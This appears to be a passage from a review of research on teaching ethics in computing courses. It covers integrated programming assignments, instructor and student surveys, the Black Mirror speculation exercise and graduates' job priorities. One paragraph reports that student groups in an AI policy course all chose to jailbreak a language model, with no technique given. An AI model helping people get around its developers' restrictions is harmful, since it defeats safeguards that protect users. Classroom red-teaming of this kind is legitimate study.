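| Learned from the ads assignment | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| Learned from the admissions assignment | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| Found the ads assignment interesting | 20% | 57% | 23% |
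| Found the admissions assignment interesting | 13% | 51% | 36% |

The admissions assignment did well, and the ads assignment did about as well as ordinary homework. Fiesler and colleagues conclude that the new assignments did not detract from the course, and the numbers support this as far as students can judge their own learning. Fifty-one percent of students were interested in more such assignments in later programming classes, and 15 percent were uninterested.

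These results are less certain because only about a fifth of the class responded. The 33 percent who learned more from the admissions assignment were about 45 students. Fiesler and colleagues suspect that disruption from COVID-19 was partly responsible for the low response rate. If students who liked the course were more likely to respond, the true figures would be lower. In the course with many communication and journalism students, seven of 214 responded, too few to report as percentages.

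One open-ended question in the survey asked students to describe an ethics concept from the class. Many mentioned biased algorithms, personalization or privacy, but some thought ethics meant plagiarism, which the assignments hadn't covered. One student who had just finished the admissions assignment wrote that the program had no ethical implications for the programmer, who was only following instructions. This is close to the "I'm just an engineer" attitude that Fiesler wants such assignments to prevent.

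Instructors and teaching assistants noticed that students who struggled with the code paid less attention to the ethics because they were trying to get the graded part right. Engagement seemed lowest in the course with many students from non-technical majors, who tended to struggle most. This complicates the argument that integration benefits students who will never take a computing ethics course, since some of them had the least attention to spare for the ethics. Fiesler and colleagues suggest putting the ethics into assignments that students usually find easy, or discussing the dilemma before anyone has to write code.

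Grading was also difficult. Large programming courses rely on software that runs each student's program and compares the output with the correct answer. Suppose one student ignores interest scores of zero and another sends those applicants to a human reviewer. Both choices are defensible, but the programs produce different lists, and the software would mark at least one wrong. Fiesler and colleagues left the ethical material ungraded in the three large courses, and wondered whether students would take it more seriously if it were "on the test". They recommend short written answers marked pass or fail, or brief interviews in which students explain their programs.

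In two of the courses, guest speakers gave 15- to 30-minute talks after the assignments. Fiesler and colleagues suggest reducing the need for this outside help by training the teaching assistants in the ethics content or putting one of them in charge of it.

In summer 2020, a former teaching assistant in the course for communication and journalism students taught a version of it to 17 students, with ethics in every module and graded written reflections. Eleven answered a survey, and an assignment on autonomous vehicles interested them most. One reported learning to parse data and "that code does not have empathy". The complete redesign went more smoothly because the trial had started with individual assignments, but a class of 17 avoids most of the problems of teaching 700.

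### Ethics or a realistic setting

Even if every student had responded, the survey could not have shown that ethics made the admissions assignment interesting. College admissions is a real process that most of these students had recently been through, and earlier research had found that realistic settings improve pass rates and retention in introductory computing courses, with or without a dilemma. The ads assignment had the added appeal of letting students write their own ads, and many wrote more than expected. Fiesler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects.

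A better test would need a third assignment. One group of students could rank college applicants, another could use the same code to rank hiking trails by length and scenery, and a third could do the original exercise. If the first two groups were equally interested, the realistic setting would explain the result. An instructor who only wanted livelier homework could then use the hiking trails without guest speakers. The case for the admissions version would depend on whether it taught students some ethics, which a survey about interest doesn't measure.

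### A hundred papers with the same weakness

These limitations are normal for the field. *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers published through August 2022 in the computing education conferences and journals of the Association for Computing Machinery. Fiesler was one of the reviewers, and the papers reviewed include all three of the trials above.

Only 41 of the papers Brown and colleagues reviewed defined ethics. Sixty-nine evaluated the teaching they described, most often with student self-report surveys, course evaluations or instructors' reflections. That count is generous because it includes any paper that discussed course evaluations, however informally. Few papers tested what students knew about ethics. Four described a questionnaire for measuring attitudes, confidence or similar qualities, and in all four students rated their agreement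 with statements.

Measurement is weak partly because definitions are missing. Ethics in a programming course could mean knowing privacy law, applying a moral theory, or noticing whom a program might hurt, and each would need a different test. An instructor who hasn't chosen among them will find it easier to ask students whether they enjoyed the class. Brown and colleagues recommend that researchers state their learning goals and compare results before and after teaching. They reviewed only computing education venues, so they may have missed better evaluations published elsewhere.

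### Two AI courses in 2025

Jayapal and colleagues came closer to measuring learning. They work at Boulder and at TERC, an education research organization, and none of them took part in Fiesler's trials. In spring 2024 they added ethics to the lectures, homework and team project of a graduate machine learning course. In one assignment, students predicted from voice and physiological data whether a job applicant was hireable, then discussed the consequences of using such a system. For the project, students built a model to detect depression from speech, checked whether it leaked private information or worked worse for some groups, and tried to reduce the bias.

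Thirty-three students completed surveys both before and after the course. They rated 28 statements about AI ethics and wrote short essays on three cases, including a company that used machine learning to choose ten job candidates to interview. Their attitudes did not change significantly. Students agreed very strongly at the start that designers should consider ethics, with an average rating of about 2.5 out of a maximum of 3, so their ratings had little room to rise.

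The essays did improve in depth, though students didn't raise more issues than before. The researchers scored how deeply students discussed each issue, from 0 for no mention to 3 for an analysis of trade-offs. A student who wrote only that privacy was a concern got 1, whereas Skirpan and colleagues would have given that answer full credit. The average score rose from 1.40 to 1.60 across everyone who responded, and by slightly more among the 33 who wrote both times.

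This is a small gain, and without a control group it is unclear how much of it came from the ethics teaching. Students also answered the same questions twice, which may have improved their answers. The result leaves out fairness, one of the main topics of the course, because the three researchers, who had designed the study together, agreed only about half the time on how deeply a student had discussed it. A teaching assistant with 200 essays to grade will also have trouble judging this.

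Students' attitude scores were not correlated with the depth of their essays, which may be the most useful finding. At least in this class, agreeing that ethics matters appears to be different from being able to analyze a case. This is a reason to doubt the many studies that measure only attitudes.

Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Policy Module*, relied on an attitude survey. Weichert had first tried the module in a graduate machine learning course and admitted that it did not adequately connect ethics to the technical content. The 2025 version ran in a standalone ethics course and added a technical assignment. Groups of students could either make an AI model adhere better to an ethical principle or "jailbreak" a model, which means getting around its developers' restrictions. All 18 groups chose to jailbreak one.

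Forty-four students answered a survey before the module and 30 after it. Their average answers changed significantly on six of 14 statements. After the module, they worried more about the ethical impact of current AI, wanted governments and companies to do more to protect society, and felt more able to discuss regulation. But they were also slightly more likely to think that existing government regulation was adequate. Weichert and colleagues compared the later answers with the earlier average as if that average were exact, which makes the changes look more certain than they are. It also isn't clear that wanting more regulation counts as learning, since a student could study the subject carefully and want less.

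The assignment could have provided a better measure of learning, because each group had to propose a policy that would prevent the harm it had demonstrated. Some suggested a workable mechanism, such as a filter that checks a model's answers before the user sees them, but many wrote little more than that the model shouldn't respond that way. A test of learning should capture this difference, but the instructors graded the work on completion.

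Written work is also becoming harder to interpret. Jayapal and colleagues could not tell whether any students had used generative AI to write their essays. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), an account of a course at the University of Washington Bothell, starts from the fact that language models can complete most of the assignments in an introductory AI course. Students endorsed a bill of rights that limits how their instructor may use AI and requires the instructor to personally complete any AI-generated assignment before setting it. The document began with an AI-generated prompt, so it is hard to know how much of its ethical thinking was the students' own.

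## What instructors and students say about ethics in their courses

The instructors in these trials had already agreed to have ethics in their courses. Smith and colleagues surveyed computing instructors more generally, reaching 138 people who had taught computing in higher education in the previous two years. About 92 percent were in the United States. Each respondent chose one course, such as the one they taught most often, and answered about half of the questions about that course and the rest about ethics in computing education as a whole. Smith and colleagues deliberately left "ethics" undefined, so one person might have been thinking of privacy law and another of social justice.

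### Support in principle

Ninety-three percent of respondents agreed that students gain from discussing ethics in computing classes, and the same share agreed that it prepares them for a career. Seventy-six percent said it doesn't reduce students' ability to learn core computing topics. But 68 percent thought that including ethics takes a substantial amount of an instructor's time, and 51 percent thought some computing topics have no ethical side. Twenty-three percent believed students need a grounding in computing before they can think about its ethics, whereas Fiesler argues for starting in the first programming course. Most of that 23 percent left ethics out of their own courses.

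The sample probably overstates instructors' enthusiasm for teaching ethics. The recruitment message said the survey was about including ethics in the curriculum, and respondents weren't paid, so instructors who found the subject tedious had little reason to respond.

Of the 138 respondents, 118 said whether their chosen course included ethics. Seventy-six (64 percent) said it did and 42 (36 percent) said it didn't. The 64 percent is far above the 12 percent of technical AI courses that mentioned ethics in the 2019 survey of top programs. Much of that gap could exist because people interested in ethics were more likely to volunteer, or because some instructors teach ethics without listing it in the syllabus. Some of the 76 courses may also have been standalone ethics courses.

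### Six reasons for leaving ethics out

Smith and colleagues asked the 42 why their course had no ethics in it, and sorted the written answers into six reasons:

1. Another course or department should teach it.
2. Technical topics have priority, and there are already too many of them.
3. The course has nothing to do with ethics. Instructors of algorithms and mathematical courses tended to say this.
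4. The instructor doesn't control the curriculum. One had no seat on the committee that designed the course, and another had to follow a textbook with no ethics in it.
5. Instructors lack time, incentives or encouragement. One would have had to drop a topic or two and change the grading.
6. Ethics distracts students from core concepts. About 40 percent of the instructors who left ethics out agreed with this.

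Only 40 percent of the 42 instructors said that a specific barrier had stopped them from adding ethics to their course. The rest said nothing had, so many of them had decided against it. Training and ready-made assignments would help instructors who want to add ethics and can't, but may do little for those who think their course is fine without it.

Some instructors who saw no connection between ethics and their course might change their minds if shown one. An algorithms instructor who was passionate about ethics doubted that any topic in computer science was free of ethical questions, but hadn't thought of an ethical question that suited the course. The instructor added that the connection would have been obvious for machine learning. Another respondent had considered how to bring communities and context into discrete mathematics, and thought that teaching anything about algorithms without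 mentioning algorithmic bias did students a disservice.

### Someone to discuss it with

Smith and colleagues compared the answers of instructors who included ethics in their courses with the answers of those who didn't, and found one statistically significant difference. Instructors who included ethics were more likely to have a professional community to discuss it with, such as their department, their research field or people on Twitter.

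The chi-squared statistic for this difference was 16.4. Chi-squared measures how far a table of counts departs from what we would expect if two things were unrelated. It grows with both the strength of the relationship and the number of people surveyed, so on its own it is a poor guide to strength. Cramér's V corrects for the number of people. For a table with two rows and two columns, we calculate V by dividing chi-squared by the number of respondents and taking the square root. V runs from 0, when there is no association, to 1, when one answer completely predicts the other.

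Here V was 0.376, a moderate association. As a hypothetical example, V would be about 0.37 if 56 of the 76 instructors who taught ethics (74 percent) had such a community, compared with 15 of the 42 who didn't teach it (36 percent). Researchers who compare many answers will find some differences by chance, but a chi-squared of 16.4 in a two-by-two table would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 tries.

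Smith and colleagues infer that a community is an important support for teaching ethics. That may be true, but instructors who already teach ethics may also look for others who do, or a department that cares about ethics may encourage people both to teach it and to talk about it. To separate these explanations, researchers could invite a randomly chosen half of a group of instructors to join a working group on ethics, then count how many in each half had added ethics to a course a year later.

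### The same obstacles in newer surveys

Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, surveyed 318 computing educators in the United States between December 2022 and April 2023. This sample leans towards ethics even more, since 262 respondents had taught it. Unlike Smith and colleagues, Barkhuff and colleagues counted the reasons the others gave for not teaching ethics. About 46 people answered this question, and they could choose several reasons.

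| Reason for not teaching ethics | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Little flexibility in course content | 57% | 26 |
| Other courses should cover it | 46% | 21 |
| Unfamiliar with ethics | 33% | 15 |
| Takes a lot of time | 24% | 11 |
| Too few rewards or incentives in the department | 20% | 9 |

Respondents to both surveys mentioned crowded or fixed course content, the belief that ethics belongs in another course, and a lack of time and incentives. The results on irrelevance are harder to compare because the questions were different. Only one person told Barkhuff and colleagues that ethics wasn't relevant to computing, but an instructor can believe that ethics matters to computing and still see no connection to a topic like sorting a list.

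The surveys also differ on whether instructors feel able to teach ethics. Smith and colleagues found that 67 percent of their respondents felt confident about including ethics and only 15 percent did not, and concluded that lack of confidence wasn't a significant barrier. In the newer survey, a third of those who had never taught ethics gave unfamiliarity as a reason. Fifteen people is a small number, but they are the kind of instructor who would have to start teaching ethics if including it became standard practice, whereas the 67 percent includes many who already teach it.

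In the 2023 survey by Barkhuff and colleagues, 72 percent of instructors chose a team from several disciplines to teach ethics, while 23 percent chose computing faculty. When asked whether faculty from departments such as philosophy should teach ethics instead of computing faculty, 71.5 percent rejected the idea. On format, 57 percent wanted both a standalone ethics course and ethics integrated into other courses, which is Fiesler's position. Another 25 percent wanted integration only, and 14 percent wanted only a standalone course.

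Fifty-nine percent of the instructors who taught ethics said they covered research ethics, but Fiesler, Garrett and Beard found it in only 16 of 115 syllabi. Barkhuff and colleagues suggest that instructors may teach the topic without listing it. Instructors may also overstate what their courses cover, so the true figure could be somewhere in between.

In *Who Teaches AI Ethics?*, Aljedaani, Parthasarathy PD and Aljohani (2026) asked 91 American instructors about AI ethics. They too found that instructors were strongly inclined to teach the subject but faced persistent barriers, even in AI, where the algorithms instructor thought the connection to ethics was obvious.

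When Barkhuff and colleagues asked instructors what would help them include more ethics, 87 percent chose case studies or other active exercises, and 3 percent said they had all they needed.

### The Black Mirror Writers Room

Fiesler designed one such exercise for a technology ethics class and put the slides online, where dozens of instructors have picked it up. It borrows its form from *Black Mirror*, a television series whose episodes typically take a familiar technology a step further and show the harm that follows. Students work in small groups:

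1. They pick a technology or an issue, such as algorithmic bias or social media privacy.
2. They push it forward and ask where it might be in the future.
3. They work out what harm it could do, and choose the person whose story would show that harm best.
4. They pitch an episode, using a slide that looks like a Netflix listing.
5. They turn to the "Light Mirror" and ask how to prevent the future they have just described.

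In How We Get To Next's *Black Mirror, Light Mirror*, Fiesler gives the example of a system that infers from people's social media posts that they are ill and sends them medicine. If its owners designed it purely for profit, it might use how depressed someone seemed to estimate whether an advertisement for antidepressants or heroin was more likely to make a sale.

At the last step, Fiesler presses students to say what the people who build the system could do, because she thinks "We should have laws for that" is too easy an answer. But laws can also be the right answer, and Raji and colleagues, who trace much of the harm from AI to institutions, would probably want students to spend longer discussing them.

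The exercise gives students practice in ethical speculation, not forecasting. Fiesler argues that people who can think through the ethics of a technology 50 years away can do the same for one they might build next week. This is plausible, but the evidence so far covers only how the exercise goes in class.

For *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, Klassen and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 university instructors who had used the exercise or a similar one of their own. They recruited through social media and a public document where users of the slides could add their names, so the sample probably leaves out people who tried the exercise once and gave up.

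The instructors said students enjoyed the exercise, including some who were surprised to be asked to be creative. In a course on accessibility, students wrote about an autistic job applicant who doesn't make eye contact, fails to impress an AI interviewer, and can then never get a job anywhere. Students in another course imagined a medical app that has replaced human diagnosis and doesn't recognize a pandemic.

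One instructor used the exercise in a machine learning class alongside a lecture on ethical issues. This instructor was comfortable explaining k-nearest neighbors, a method that classifies a new case based on the most similar known cases, but was reluctant to lecture on ethics and doubted that anyone could. The exercise let students reason about harm without needing an authority to lead them. Many instructors may have similar doubts about lecturing on ethics. Barkhuff and colleagues found that 80 percent of the instructors they surveyed used lectures to teach ethics, but only 5 percent thought students found lectures the most engaging method.

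This only partly avoids the problem of expertise. Another instructor wanted a primer on the ethical issues before leading the discussion, and a teacher who can't tell a thoughtful answer from a glib one will struggle to help students improve their answers.

### Whose harms students imagine

Morgan Ames, who used the exercise at Berkeley, thought speculation was useful but warned that people rely heavily on their own experience when speculating. When Ames worked as a user experience designer, colleagues who had to imagine a user almost always described a middle-class white person.

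The interviews give some support to this criticism. None of the specific examples that instructors described to Klassen and Fiesler involved race, although gender came up several times. Most of the instructors also said they had few students of color. The 12 instructors were describing examples from memory, so students may have written others that did involve race. But a class that never considers race would be unlikely to foresee a product like the one that labeled a Black woman a gorilla.

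Asking students to invent scenarios can also be a problem when some of them already live with what the others are imagining. One instructor worried about asking a class to imagine secret police with facial recognition, because a student might come from a country where this is normal.

In *Putting the ''Black'' in Black Mirror*, Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) ran the exercise in design workshops with Black women and femmes (people with a feminine gender expression). The researchers drew on design principles from Afrofuturism, a movement that imagines the future from Black perspectives, and presented the pitches as an anthology of fiction. The stories dealt with survival, resistance and reimagined technology. Participants used the stories to propose better systems as well as to criticize existing ones.

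The workshops fit Ames's point that people speculate from what they know. But they don't solve the problem for an instructor with few Black students, who can't reasonably expect those few to supply all the missing stories. A more practical option in that case is Klassen and Fiesler's earlier suggestion to pair the exercise with lessons on how designers can learn from people unlike themselves and involve them in the work.

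### Projects that nobody will use

If students apply ethical speculation to their own work, it should show in group projects, where they build something of their own. Tran and Fiesler (2024), in *It's Not Exactly Meant to Be Realistic*, held 11 focus groups with 29 students at Boulder who were working on such projects. About two-thirds of the participants were graduate students, many with first degrees from other universities. Each focus group was an existing project team of two to six. Team members wrote their answers silently on a shared board before discussing them. The researchers asked about "impact" before they used the word "ethics".

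Ethics played a very small part in the projects. The usual explanation was that the projects weren't real. One student expected only the team, the professor and perhaps a classmate or two to see the software, so it could hardly hurt anyone. That is true of most coursework, but universities assign these projects as practice for professional work, and students who skip ethical questions every time are also practicing skipping them. Students who did consider the effects of their projects often thought only of good ones.

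Many students also thought ethics lay outside an engineer's job. One said the software engineering course trained them for the work "rather than concentrating on [the] impact". Another guessed that ethical implications were "probably another department of the company", much like the computer scientist in Fiesler's essay who was just an engineer. Students could see why ethics came up in AI or security courses, but mostly not why it came up in general software engineering. Some instructors similarly call ethics essential but leave it to another course.

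The students wanted clearer guidance than they had received. They asked for rules, case studies, expert feedback and time in the schedule. One complained that a lecture had treated every question as subjective, and thought there must be some definite dos and don'ts. Teachers tend to value this openness, and Fiesler's syllabus analysis found that critical thinking and seeing several perspectives were among the most common goals of ethics courses. Tran and Fiesler recommend combining rules with critical thinking, since a new technology may raise questions that no rule covers. Some of the students' ideas were ordinary engineering practices. One suggested planning for an "anti-user", who tries to use the app as unethically as possible.

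Several students also wanted credit for their work on ethics. One said the rubric should give points for considering a project's impact, because people won't think about it unless they're asked to. This supports grading the ethics material, which Fiesler and colleagues had not done in their large programming courses.

The study included only 29 students at one university, so it can't show how common these attitudes are, and students may speak differently in front of teammates. Tran and Fiesler offer it as a starting point. Their most useful proposal is that students should practice spotting a problem and then persuading someone with the power to fix it. They cite a follow-up of former students by Diane Horton and colleagues. Those who had taken ethics modules were more likely to report encountering ethical issues at work, but fewer than half said their training had explicitly helped when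 they did.

### What counts in a job search

For *Entering the Techlash*, Sarder and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 Boulder students who were about to graduate with computing-related degrees. To discourage high-minded answers, the researchers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about ethics, and began by asking what they looked for in a job.

None of the 12 thought that knowing about ethics would help them get a job, and many thought it might put an employer off. But most thought it would help them do the job better. One said that a developer who considers how many people would suffer if a system failed will work harder to make it safe.

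Almost all the students would overlook most ethical problems for a high salary, and many recognized that this was hypocritical. One imagined earning $400,000 a year at Facebook for a couple of years and then retiring. But many would refuse work that endangered lives, and one had decided against a job at Tesla after reading about its treatment of women and minorities, reasoning that an intern couldn't change anything.

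Instructors and students disagree less than these answers suggest. When 93 percent of the instructors in the 2023 survey said that ethics prepares students for a career, many may have meant that it makes students better at the work, and most of these students agreed. They differ over whether it helps students get hired. A student with one free evening before an interview will practice coding problems. Sarder and Fiesler interviewed no recruiters, so the students could be wrong about employers, but their belief still affects what they choose to learn.

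Most students who had encountered ethics modules in technical courses found them cursory. One described the last day of most classes as "oh, and also remember there are ethics". Garrett and colleagues saw the same treatment in AI syllabi.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* supports the interviews with a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Of the six job considerations listed, respondents ranked pay highest, with an average rank of 2.31 out of 7, and ethical concerns lowest, at 5.01. Sixty-five percent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who had applied to a company despite a concern about something it did, only 55 percent said that learning more made them less likely to apply.

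Nearly all of the respondents attended universities that taught ethics in some form, so some exposure to the subject isn't enough to make it a graduate's top priority. The survey had no comparable group without that teaching, so we can't tell from it whether the teaching had an effect. A ranking is also weak evidence of how much people care about ethics. Several respondents were desperate for any job, and someone who takes ethics seriously may still give priority to paying the rent.

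The survey also asked what respondents thought was the typical view in their field. Twenty-two percent were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1 percent thought that level of concern was typical. For companies that harm people's mental health, the figures were 23 and 6 percent. The researchers conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care. This may be true, but if fewer than a quarter are strongly concerned, a student could correctly say that strong concern isn't typical. If students do believe they are alone in worrying, they are probably less likely to raise a problem at work. A discussion in a technical course would at least let them find out what their classmates think.
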